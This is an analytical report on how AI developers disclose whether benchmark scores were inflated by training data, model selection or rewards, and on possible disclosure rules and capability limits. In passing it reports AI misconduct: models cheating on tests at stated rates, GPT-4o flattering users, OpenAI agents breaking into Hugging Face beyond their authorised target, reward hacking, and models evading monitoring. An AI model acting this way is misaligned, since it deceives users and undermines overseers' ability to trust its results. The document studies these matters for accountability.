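| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Readers can't tell from the rates what caused the differences. A low rate could come from better-designed rewards, training against cheating, or the model recognizing that it is being tested. Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so readers can't infer a model's rate from its developer.

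### Whether naming the rewarded metric is enough

A climate group that names its tuning targets has told users most of what they need to know. For an AI model, the equivalent statement might be "we rewarded the model for passing programming tests". How useful this is depends on how easily a model can satisfy the grader without doing the task. A program that checks every step of a formal proof accepts very little except valid proofs, so naming the metric is nearly enough. A short list of test cases or a judging model accepts many more wrong answers, so readers also need to know what kind of grader was used, how often the answers it accepted were wrong, and whether the same grader produced the published score.

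The Mellum2 and Olmo 3 papers already describe their graders in part, but neither gives the share of rewarded answers that were wrong. That figure would help most in distinguishing a model's skill at the task from its ability to get answers accepted by the grader.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows why the weight of a reward matters too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. It explained in May that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery. OpenAI had added the new reward deliberately but had not intended this effect. A list of rewarded metrics would have included "user feedback" without giving readers any reason to worry.

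Publishing too much about a grader could affect later models, which developers train on text from the internet. The experiments on o3 showed that documents about a grader's preferences can change how a model behaves, but they used about 4,600 documents for each set of beliefs, so a paragraph in a system card would probably have little effect. Publishing a grader's exact rules or code would be riskier, and would also let competitors copy expensive work. To interpret a score, readers need only the type of grader, how often it wrongly accepts answers, and any overlap with the evaluation, none of which would help a model much in satisfying the grader.

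Developers can report only the effects they have found. OpenAI, for example, identified the role of its new reward only after releasing the update. So a statement about rewards that was accurate when published may need correcting later, while people are still citing the score.

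## What AI developers report now and what the rules require

In September 2026, OpenAI published safety results for GPT-6 Astra and explained six days later how the tests related to training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September. OpenAI's announcement of the model cited a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the break-in in August.

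On 9 September, OpenAI revised the card to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. It also clarified how its "honeypot" test, which offers the model a tempting way to break the rules, related to training and to the break-in. The honeypot test is probably the one in the announcement.

The clarification matters because it affects how to interpret the 0% rate. If OpenAI had trained Astra on similar scenarios, the result would mainly show that the model had learned to behave well in them. A test written after training would give better evidence of how the model behaves in new situations, though the training could still have included other scenarios inspired by the same break-in. OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

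The same question arises for capability scores. OpenAI reports 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, against 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, discloses that OpenAI funded its development and has exclusive access to part of it, as the software company Vellum points out. This access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a separate score on the problems it cannot see would help readers judge whether the access made a difference.

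### What Anthropic states about six benchmarks

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, has a separate entry for each capability benchmark, so a reader can check which kinds of exposure each entry covers. In the table, "not stated" means the entry does not address the question.

| Benchmark | Were test items in the training data? | Did scores guide the choice of model or settings? | Did training reward similar tasks? |
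|---|---|---|---|
| ArXivMath (research mathematics) | Possibly; Anthropic did not check | Not stated | Not stated |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| DeepSWE (programming) | The benchmark's makers wrote new tasks to avoid this | Not stated | Not stated |
| FrontierCode (programming) | Not stated | Anthropic cites the setting with the highest score and plots the others | Not stated |
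| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The ArXivMath entry is the most candid. The benchmark's problems come from the abstracts of recent papers, and Anthropic used the June 2026 set. The model's training data also extend to June 2026, so Anthropic acknowledges that they may include some of these abstracts.

This could easily affect the comparison with other models. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% on the 49 problems without tools and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.73%, a difference of a little over two problems. If Mythos 5.1 got three problems right only because it had learned the answers from the abstracts, it would otherwise have scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol. To check, Anthropic would have had to search its training data for only 49 papers.

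A model with web access might find the answers to Humanity's Last Exam online during the test, so Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam. It also had another model, Claude Opus 5, review every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if the tested model was confirmed to have retrieved it from such a source. These precautions make the score of 65.0% with tools more credible. But they can't detect answers that the model learned in training, and those could affect both that score and the score of 60.9% without tools.

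The FrontierCode entry shows how disclosing the choice of a reported score can help a reader. Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort, one of its five effort levels, and Anthropic cites that score, 63.6%. The entry explains that at higher levels the model makes more small changes outside the assigned task, which the benchmark counts as failures. It also plots the scores at the other levels.

With this information, a reader can estimate how much luck might have contributed. If each of the 150 tasks were scored as pass or fail, the standard error would be about 3.9 points. By the earlier formula, the best of five equally good settings would score at most 4.6 points too high on average. The real excess is probably much smaller, because every setting was tested on the same tasks and Anthropic gives a plausible reason for the decline.

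These scores all come from the model's final snapshot, so Anthropic has not cited a better score from an earlier checkpoint. But Anthropic does not state in the entries whether it used any of these benchmarks to choose the final snapshot.

### Changes to the test and the grader

A developer can also raise a score by changing the test. Anthropic changed several, and its card describes how. For CritPt, a set of 71 physics problems, it had experts correct 31 problem statements flagged as ambiguous, incomplete or mistyped. For ProgramBench, in which a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, it dropped 34 of the 200 tasks.

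The ProgramBench change is easier to trust because it followed a rule that did not depend on Claude's answers. Anthropic dropped a task if the original program scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests. The CritPt corrections may all be improvements too, but it is unclear from the entry who flagged the problems, or whether they did so after seeing Claude fail them. If people looked for errors mainly in the problems Claude got wrong, the corrections would tend to raise its score, even if each was justified.

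The card also names the models used as graders. Claude Opus 4.6 graded Humanity's Last Exam and DRACO, a benchmark of research reports, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the corrected physics problems. The DRACO paper used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which is no longer available. According to Anthropic, that paper shows that changing the grader can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the models' ranking, so Anthropic warns against comparing its scores with the paper's.

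The entries for these benchmarks name the grader but do not state whether that model, or a similar one, also judged answers during training, so readers cannot assess reward exposure from the entries alone.

### Short accounts of training

Anthropic's description of the training data is much less specific than its benchmark entries. It lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It also mentions removing duplicates and classifying the data, but it doesn't name any benchmarks.

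Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the new system card, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the card's training summary and earlier ones. The new card does have sections on impossible tasks and on reward hacking (gaining rewards in unintended ways) during training. These sections are closer to reward exposure, but a model's general tendency to exploit graders is different from the effect of a particular reward on a particular score. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the previous generation of models, listed their training data and methods as undisclosed.

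OpenAI's training summary for GPT-6 Astra is short too. In the card's table of contents, "Model Data and Training" begins on page 6 and the next section on page 7. The section on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning begins on page 43 and runs for more than 25 pages. A page is enough to describe training in general, but not to explain how it relates to every benchmark a developer cites. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, also has a section on data and training.

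Anthropic was more specific in its card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, which discussed contamination at length. According to a summary on Hugo Bowne-Anderson's website, Anthropic filtered its training data for benchmark material, including images, but accepted that some would inevitably get through. For SWE-bench, it had a Claude model compare each solution with the official one and give it a memorization score between 0 and 1. The September card's table of contents lists no section on contamination, and its SWE-bench entry includes no memorization score.

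Developers of open models often disclose more. The K2-Horizon team reported on training exposure, the Olmo 3 team reported on selection exposure, and Moonshot reported the effect of leaving cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. But these developers answered different questions, so a reader would have to piece their answers together to compare all three exposures across developers.

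### What the voluntary standards cover

System cards grew out of model cards, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted developers to publish a short document with every model describing, among other things, its intended uses, training data, evaluation data and metrics. One of their example cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, lists one part of a collection of celebrity portraits as the training data and another part as the test data.

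For a small model trained on one dataset, that largely settles the question of training exposure. Such a statement is much harder to make about trillions of words from the internet. Mitchell and colleagues also accepted that developers might be unable to describe their training data in detail. Their proposal has no separate item for how test scores influenced the choice of model.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, grades companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, the average score was 41, down from 58 the year before. One indicator is whether the developer measures and discloses the overlap between its training data and the tests of its model's capabilities. Zhang and colleagues looked for the same disclosure in their audit of 30 developers, and Klyman worked on both projects.

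The indicator covers training exposure but not selection or reward exposure. It also gives developers little incentive to disclose overlap, because a company that doesn't loses one point in 100. Still, the index shows that outsiders can ask many companies the same question about exposure and publish the answers side by side.

STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025, is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It covers how a test relates to a realistic threat, how its makers built and graded it, and how well people do on it. Developers who follow it also report which version of the model they tested and how they tried to get its best performance. These details help readers detect whether developers selected among settings, but they don't show whether scores influenced which model they chose.

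STREAM has good reason to concentrate on getting the best performance, because the main worry with a dangerous ability is that a developer will underestimate it. Leaked test questions would usually make a model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake. But they would make a model look better than it is on a score that advertises mathematical ability or a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests.

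The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance in January 2026 called *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It covers choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and is meant for anyone who runs a benchmark, including people outside the company that built the model. Outside evaluators can choose a recent or private test to reduce the risk that the model was trained on it, and they can report how many settings they tried. But they can't report which scores the developer used to choose a checkpoint, or what the developer rewarded during training, unless the developer tells them.

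### What the law requires

No rule in force in early December 2026 specifically requires a developer to disclose all three exposures for each score it publishes. The European Union's rules come closest.

| Rule | What it covers | Who receives the information | Date | Exposure to cited metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: technical documentation | Training process, data and evaluation results | EU and national authorities, on request | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market | Partly, in general terms |
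| EU AI Act: summary of training content | Main sources of training data | The public | The same dates | Only if test material appears among the sources listed |
| California's SB 53 | Safety policies and assessments of catastrophic risk | The public, with some reports to the state | 1 January 2026 | Not specifically |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's law | The public and the state | 1 January 2027 | Not specifically |
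| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal safety teams, controls and outside auditors | Auditors | Auditors by 31 December 2026; standards for controls by 31 January 2027 | Not among the steps announced |

The EU AI Act requires developers of "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks, to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The documentation must describe the training process, evaluation results, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". An honest answer to that last item could reveal reward exposure, but a developer could answer "accuracy and helpfulness" without mentioning that it rewarded the model for tasks similar to a benchmark it cites.

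The documentation must also cover the data used for training, validation and testing. The Act defines validation data as data used to evaluate a trained system and to tune its settings and learning process. Testing data provide an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market. Climate science makes a very similar distinction between a tuning target and an independent test. If a developer repeatedly used a benchmark to choose settings, the benchmark served as validation data, and calling it testing data would be misleading.

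This is a promising but limited basis for disclosing selection exposure. The definitions refer to AI systems, whereas this documentation is about models, and the Act does not require developers to classify every benchmark they advertise. It also allows them to describe their data in general terms. Even a complete answer would go to the authorities, who must protect trade secrets, rather than to the people reading the scores.

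The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its model documentation form has fields for the training process, the reasons for important design choices, and how the developer obtained, selected and processed its data. As in CMIP6's form for climate models, some of the most useful answers would be free text. The EU form has no field for how a named benchmark relates to training.

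A separate chapter of the code covers safety tests of the most powerful models. Developers report on these tests to the AI Office. The chapter treats keeping test data out of training as one sign that a test is valid. Developers can do this partly by respecting canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that test makers add to their files so that others can recognise and exclude them. The chapter therefore covers whether a model was trained on data from a bioweapons test, for example, but not on data from a school mathematics test used in marketing.

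Developers must also publish a summary of their training content. The EU's template requires them to name large public datasets and the internet domains from which they collected the most text, and to describe their use of synthetic data. The summary is useful to copyright holders, but a set of 1,000 leaked test questions is far too small to be named in it. A reader might learn that a developer collected text from a large forum, but not whether the forum contained the benchmark's answers.

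Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems (National Law Review, July 2026). Those duties are separate from the ones for general-purpose models.

In the United States, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report when they release such a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how far outside evaluators took part. According to its card, Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for California's law and the EU code, and engages outside testers as part of it.

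SB 53 does not specifically cover exposure, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer cited a 0% failure rate as evidence that its model would not launch a cyberattack, but left out that it had trained the model on the same test, a court might consider that misleading. The prohibition would be much harder to apply to an inflated programming or mathematics score, for which the usual remedy would be general consumer-protection law.

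New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in early 2026 to follow California's law more closely, so it is unlikely to add much to what California requires on benchmark scores. It differs mainly in enforcement, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious safety incidents and a new state office to oversee developers.

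The White House accord is a set of voluntary commitments, not a law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to it in September 2026. Reuters (December 2026) reported that the companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The auditors could be more useful here than any of the published reports. With access to a company's training records, they could check which benchmarks it filtered out, how often its staff looked at a score, and which graders it used for rewards. But auditors normally check a company against a standard, and nobody has yet announced one that covers exposure to benchmarks.

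## What a mandatory disclosure form would contain and whether it would work

A disclosure form could give auditors the standard they lack, and regulators and leaderboards could use it too. The form described here is an illustration, not an existing or proposed rule.

The form has one row for each score the developer cites, because even the more open companies often report on only some of the tests they cite. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI credit for an overlap analysis of GPT-4 that covered six of the eight public tests it had cited, and Alibaba credit for one of Qwen2 that covered eight of 14.

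### One row for each cited score

The training exposure section covers the degrees of exposure described earlier, from copies of the test's own questions to other tasks in the same format. For each degree, the developer enters what it did on purpose, what it searched for, and what share of the test it found. It can answer "unknown" if it states what it searched, but it must fill in every cell, because a blank in CMIP6's form could mean either "none" or "skipped".

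The form would have to specify how to measure overlap between test data and training data. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a 12-word sentence in which three of the ten three-word sequences also occur in the training data. A developer could report an overlap of 100% because at least one sequence matches, 30% because three of the ten do, or 58% because the matches cover seven of the 12 words. For their own measurements, they used sequences of 13 tokens and counted overlap as likely only if matches covered at least 80% of both the question and its answer.

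In the selection exposure column, the developer enters how many variants it scored and how many times anyone looked at the results. In the reward exposure column, it enters whether training rewarded similar tasks, what kind of grader it used, whether the same grader produced the published score, and how many of the accepted answers were wrong. The last column shows who checked the row. Below the rows, the developer lists any tests it ran on the model but did not cite, and explains why it left them out.

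Here is the form for an invented model called Heron:

| Test and score | Training exposure | Selection exposure | Reward exposure | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 1,000 public problems: 94% | Copies of 12% of the problems; paraphrases unknown; practice problems modelled on the test, on purpose | 20 variants, 40 looks | Similar problems; same automatic check of the final number; under 1% of accepted answers wrong | Developer only |
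| Software repair, 500 public tasks: 62% | No copies found; paraphrases unknown; other repair tasks, on purpose | 20 variants, 100 looks | Similar tasks; same kind of automatic tests; 12% of accepted answers wrong | Outside auditor, using evaluation logs and 200 accepted answers |
| Contract review, 200 private questions written after training: 71% | No copies possible; other contract questions, on purpose | 1 variant, 1 look | Similar tasks; a judging model in training, but lawyers graded the test | The evaluator that wrote the test |

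The copied problems are the most obvious flaw in the mathematics score, but excluding them changes it very little. If Heron got all 120 right, it solved 820 of the other 880, or 93%. Choosing the best of 20 variants would add at most about 1.4 points on average. The practice problems matter more. A reader can expect Heron to solve new school problems of this design, but would need another test to judge its general mathematical ability.

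The software score needs a larger correction. With 500 tasks, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so the best of 20 equally good variants would score up to 4 points too high on average. In addition, about 12% of the accepted answers were wrong. A reader might therefore put Heron's real success rate between 51% and 55%, or lower if the developer used its 100 looks to fix particular failures.

The contract score can stay at 71%. The test is small, so the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way, but the developer had no chance to pick the best of several results. Heron was trained on similar tasks, so the score is good evidence that it can review contracts and weaker evidence that it has more legal knowledge than a rival with less of that training.

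### Who could check the answers

Most of the form describes things that happened inside a company, so checking it depends on access.

| Answer | Who could check it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of test questions | An auditor, or an outsider whose script the developer runs | The training data |
| Paraphrases and imitations | An auditor | The training data and records of how the developer made practice problems |
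| Number of variants | The operator, if it hosts the test; otherwise an auditor | The operator's records or the developer's evaluation logs |
| Number of looks | An auditor, but only as a minimum | Evaluation logs and interviews with staff |
| Rewards and graders | An auditor | The reward code and a sample of graded answers |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | Anyone who knows the subject | The model's answers on the test |

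Zhang and colleagues designed a way to check for copies of test questions in training data without making that data public. An outside group publishes the test questions and a script. The developer runs the script on its private data and gets an overlap figure for each question. It sends these figures to the outside group, which combines them into one result for each test and publishes only that.

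The researchers tried this with several companies. Nearly all were willing to share figures for individual questions as long as they did not have to identify the questions or reveal the matching text. One also shared the matching text, which let the researchers calculate the figures themselves. Another ran an early version of the script that recorded only whether there was any match, and the researchers had not managed to rerun it with that company.

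The outside group still has to trust that the developer ran the script on all its data. An auditor inside the company could catch a large omission by comparing the amount of text the script read with the amount in the training logs, but a missing set of a few thousand practice problems would be much harder to notice.

People without inside access can only test the model itself for signs that it was trained on the test questions. Zhang and colleagues describe three methods. Researchers can give the model the test's name and the start of a question, and see whether it completes the rest. They can check whether it assigns high probability to even the most unusual words in a question, which suggests that the question was in its training data. Or they can check whether it assigns higher probability to the questions in their published order than in another order.

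These methods sometimes catch a clear case. The research group Transluce found that Claude 3.5 had apparently solved broken hacking tasks by giving memorized answers. But a developer can train a model not to reveal what it has learned, and the methods also tend to miss text that appeared only a few times in the training data. So even if outsiders find no sign that a test was exposed, they can't confirm that it wasn't.

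Canary strings, the markers that test makers add to their files, have similar limits. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the test, although its training data may have included only a discussion of the string. If it can't, it may still have been trained on a copy without the marker or on the original source of the questions.

Suspicion can therefore last a long time. Critics accused OpenAI of cheating with its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, and OpenAI denied it. Zhang and colleagues cite this as an example of an accusation that is hard to verify. An auditor with the training data and evaluation logs could have told readers which puzzles o3 had been trained on and how many versions of the model OpenAI had scored.

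### Law, listing rules and audits

CMIP can require documentation because it controls the shared archive, where modelling groups want a place. A few AI evaluators are in the same position. Chatbot Arena controls access to its voters, and the owner of a private test can refuse to run it. Either could require a completed row before publishing a score, and could fill in part of the row from its own records.

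Such a condition would not apply to most of the scores in a system card, because a developer can run a public benchmark itself and publish the result on its own website. The benchmark's makers could put a disclosure rule in its licence, but a university group is unlikely to sue a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars to enforce it. Leaderboard operators also need the leading models, since few people would consult a ranking without them. A single operator with strict rules could lose those models to a competitor, so several operators would have to adopt the same rules at once.

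A law could cover every score a developer cites, wherever the score appears. The simplest version would require companies above a certain size to publish a row with any benchmark result they advertise, and would treat a false row like any other misleading statement. European regulators already collect some of this information, but buyers don't see it. A legislature would struggle to keep up with testing methods, so it would do better to require the disclosure and let a standards body maintain the form.

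Penalties could lead developers to disclose less. A company that searches its data carelessly for test questions and writes "none found" risks a fine, which it could avoid by never searching and truthfully writing "unknown". A law would therefore have to require a basic search for copies and accept "unknown" only for what that search can't detect.

Only an audit gives someone outside the company access to the training data and the reward code. Readers learn nothing from an audit alone, because the auditor normally reports to the company or a regulator. The company also usually chooses and pays the auditor, which is a reason to publish the auditor's name and what the auditor could examine.

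Leaderboards and owners of private tests could require the form soonest, because they need nobody's permission. Only a law could require it for scores that companies calculate and advertise themselves, and even then only an audit could establish whether the entries about rewards and practice problems were true.

### "We cannot know" and "everything is exposed"

Developers can report what they decided and what they searched, even if they cannot know what a model learned from trillions of words. Zhang and colleagues point out that test questions can also reach the training data without appearing on a web page. When outsiders test a model through a company's servers, the company may store the questions and train a later model on them. It may not know which prompts were test questions, but it knows whether it trains on users' prompts and could state that in the form.

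If developers could answer only yes or no, every row would probably read "exposed", and readers would learn nothing from them. All three of Heron's rows contain some exposure, but one score hardly changes, one falls by 7 to 11 points, and one needs no correction.

The limited evidence from real models also suggests that rows would differ. The AI company Writer ran the script from Zhang and colleagues on the training data for its Palmyra model and found some overlap with 13 of the 27 tests it checked. Those 13 did not all have the same problem. Matches with a test built from news comments may only mean that the test and the training data quote the same articles, while a match with a complete mathematics question suggests that the model has seen the problem. A useful form would therefore ask for a few examples of the matching text along with the percentage.

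### Trade secrets, box-ticking and the cost to small developers

Companies will object that the form reveals trade secrets, but recent disclosures make this objection less convincing. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures for how well successive OpenAI models predict text. He acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged that shared safety measures were more urgent. Anthropic published its own figures less than two weeks later. These figures probably reveal more about a company's progress than the number of checkpoints it scored on a coding test would.

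Both companies chose what to publish, though, so this does not show that they would accept a compulsory form. The objection is strongest for practice problems, because the way a company generates them may be among its most valuable methods, and a detailed description would help its rivals. But readers only need to know that the problems imitate a particular test and how many there were, and an auditor could confirm that without publishing anything else.

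Box-ticking is a more serious danger. A developer could copy the same sentence into every row, or search for copies of test questions in a way unlikely to find any. OpenAI's method for GPT-4 checked only three randomly chosen 50-character strings from each test question, which would easily miss a partly rewritten question. Free-text answers, like those in ES-DOC's form for climate models, make box-ticking easier.

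Fields that ask for numbers are harder to fill in mechanically than free text, and follow-up questions also help. Zhang and colleagues wrote to developers, and in response Writer ran the script, Alibaba added an analysis to its technical report, and Apple named the benchmarks it had filtered for. The American climate centres described their use of historical warming more precisely after a reviewer pressed them. A form would need a reviewer with the time and authority to send back vague entries.

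The cost to small developers depends on which field of the form they are filling in. Searching the training data for copies of test questions costs the most, because training sets often run to several terabytes. But the script holds the questions in memory and reads the data once, so checking 30 tests costs little more than checking one. The search also costs more when there is more data, so the largest companies would pay the most. Counting variants costs almost nothing if the evaluation software keeps a log.

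Many small developers start from another company's model and train it further. They have no access to the original data, so they would report most of their training exposure as "unknown, inherited from the base model". That answer is accurate and points the reader to the base model's form. If the base model's developer never filled one in, the small developer should not be blamed for the gap.

Zhang and colleagues would let developers release their training data instead of publishing overlap figures, which would spare the most open projects much of the work. Outsiders can already find open developers' mistakes, as with the ZebraLogic questions in Olmo 3's data, so these developers would also gain from a compulsory form that exposed closed companies to similar scrutiny. Outside audits would be a much heavier burden for a university group, and a law could reasonably require them only of large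 companies.

### Private and newly written tests

Some people would prefer to replace public benchmarks with tests that developers have never seen. These tests solve the problem of copied questions better than any form could, and Heron's contract score shows why a reader should prefer them where they exist, but they have practical limits.

A test remains new only for models whose training data predates it. Later models may be trained on its questions or on discussions of them. LiveBench, a benchmark of language models, regularly adds new questions for this reason. Zhang and colleagues note that this requires funding that not every subject can attract, and that it makes results difficult to compare over time. If a model scores 70% in March and its successor scores 75% in September, readers can't easily tell whether the model improved or the questions became easier.

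A private test can stay in use longer than a public one, but its owner has to send the questions to the model. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives them. The owner can ask the developer not to keep them, but has to trust that it doesn't. Only the owner can check whether the questions are clear and the answers correct, unless it shares them with an independent reviewer. Private questions may still come from public material. The hidden part of SQuAD, a reading test, uses passages from Wikipedia that most language models have read.

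Keeping test questions secret or using new ones also doesn't prevent most of the problems covered by the form's other columns. Suppose a developer submits 20 variants to a private test and publishes the highest score. Even if no questions leaked, that score is too high by as much as it would be on a public test. If the test's owner reports which kinds of question each variant failed, the developer can also train the next variant on those subjects. A reader would learn about either practice only from the number of variants tested and the number of times the developer saw results.

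Readers can't tell from a score on new questions whether the model has practised the format or learned what the grader accepts. Outsiders can't correct for this in closed models by giving every model equal practice. Readers also can't tell whether the developer ran other new tests and left out the results.

A developer would need much less time to fill in the row for a fresh test, because it would not have to search its data for copies and the test's owner could supply the number of variants. This gives companies a useful incentive to pay for independent tests. Companies will still cite public benchmarks, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the industry standard, and fresh tests can then serve as a check on the form. If a developer reports no overlap with a public test but its model does far worse on new questions of equal difficulty, an auditor should look at the training data.

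### Companies that sell their models

The comparison with climate science is weakest on institutions. Most CMIP groups are public laboratories. They share data with other scientists, who write papers about it, review one another's work and often build models themselves. A group that explains its tuning helps these colleagues use its data properly and rarely loses anything it could have sold.

AI companies publish their evaluation scores for customers and investors. If one company discloses that it tuned its model for a programming benchmark, a buyer may choose a competitor that disclosed nothing, even if that competitor did more tuning. This is an argument for making disclosure mandatory, since a company loses less by being candid if its rivals have to answer the same questions.

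The market has not produced anything like this disclosure by itself, though one could argue that it should. A company with an unexposed score has a good reason to say so, because readers would then believe the score more. Once the cleanest companies had disclosed, readers would suspect the rest, and the next cleanest would want to disclose too, until only the worst stayed silent. One reason this hasn't happened is probably that readers can't check the claim, so a company gains almost as much from a vague assurance as from an expensive search. Another is that many customers try a model on their own work and give little attention to how its developer calculated a benchmark score.

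AI companies have less reason than climate laboratories to volunteer the information a disclosure form would require, but they are better able to produce it, and governments have more means of making them do so. Large AI companies record their experiments automatically and can afford to search their data, whereas a climate group that tuned its model over several years may have to reconstruct its reasons from people's memories. Courts and regulators can punish a company for misleading its customers, while a climate group that gives an incomplete account of its tuning risks little more than criticism from colleagues.

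### When a high score triggers a limit

So far, a developer has wanted its scores to look high. That would change if a high score obliged it to stop.

Pachocki's article of 22 November 2026 proposed perplexity as a measure that AI companies could use to set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen, so lower is better. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

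loss = −(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it had chosen between four equally likely tokens each time. Developers usually measure this after pretraining and call the first quantity the pretraining loss.

Under the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify the first limit, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

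Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), describes the drawbacks in detail.

Pretraining loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so it would have reached a limit based on loss sooner, even though it scored 137 and o3 scored 149.

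The second is that a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the model, and so stay under the limit with almost no downside. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

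An independent estimate supports the first point. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared open reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their capabilities still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If leading closed models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially if companies responded to a cap by working harder on whatever it didn't cover.

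Companies' figures are hard to compare even if every company is honest. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own data and in their own units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that models divide text into tokens differently. If one model treats a word as a single token and another splits it into two, perplexities of 16 and 4 can represent equally good predictions, because 1/16 is 1/4 × 1/4. A rule could require figures per character, which would remove this problem but still let each company choose the text. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had only a small amount of unseen text to measure with.

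A disclosure form would help here, but regulators and customers would have to watch for opposite kinds of misreporting. If some of the supposedly unseen text had leaked into training, the model would predict it too well and look more capable than it was. A company advertising its model has a reason to hide such a leak, while a company close to a limit has a reason to announce it and perhaps exaggerate it. The same applies to a test of hacking skill that triggers restrictions, where a developer could excuse a high score by saying the questions were in its training data. A regulator should therefore accept the high score until the developer has shown a lower one on fresh questions, with an independent evaluator confirming that the model was trying.

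A company could also select results to make a system look less capable. Suppose 20 equally good variants can each solve 60% of the tasks in a 500-task test, and their chance errors are independent. The best will score about 64% on average and the worst about 56%. A company could cite the highest score to customers and the lowest to a regulator, and both would be real results. It could do this only if it could choose which results to report, so for any score that triggers a limit, the form would have to require the results of every variant, starting with the highest.

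Kaplan's third drawback would also make the form harder to check. If limits on pretraining led companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, more of a model's ability would come from rewards and graders, which outsiders can't see. 凤凰网科技 reports that, besides loss, he would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Developers would have to measure all three with tests and disclose how those tests had influenced training.
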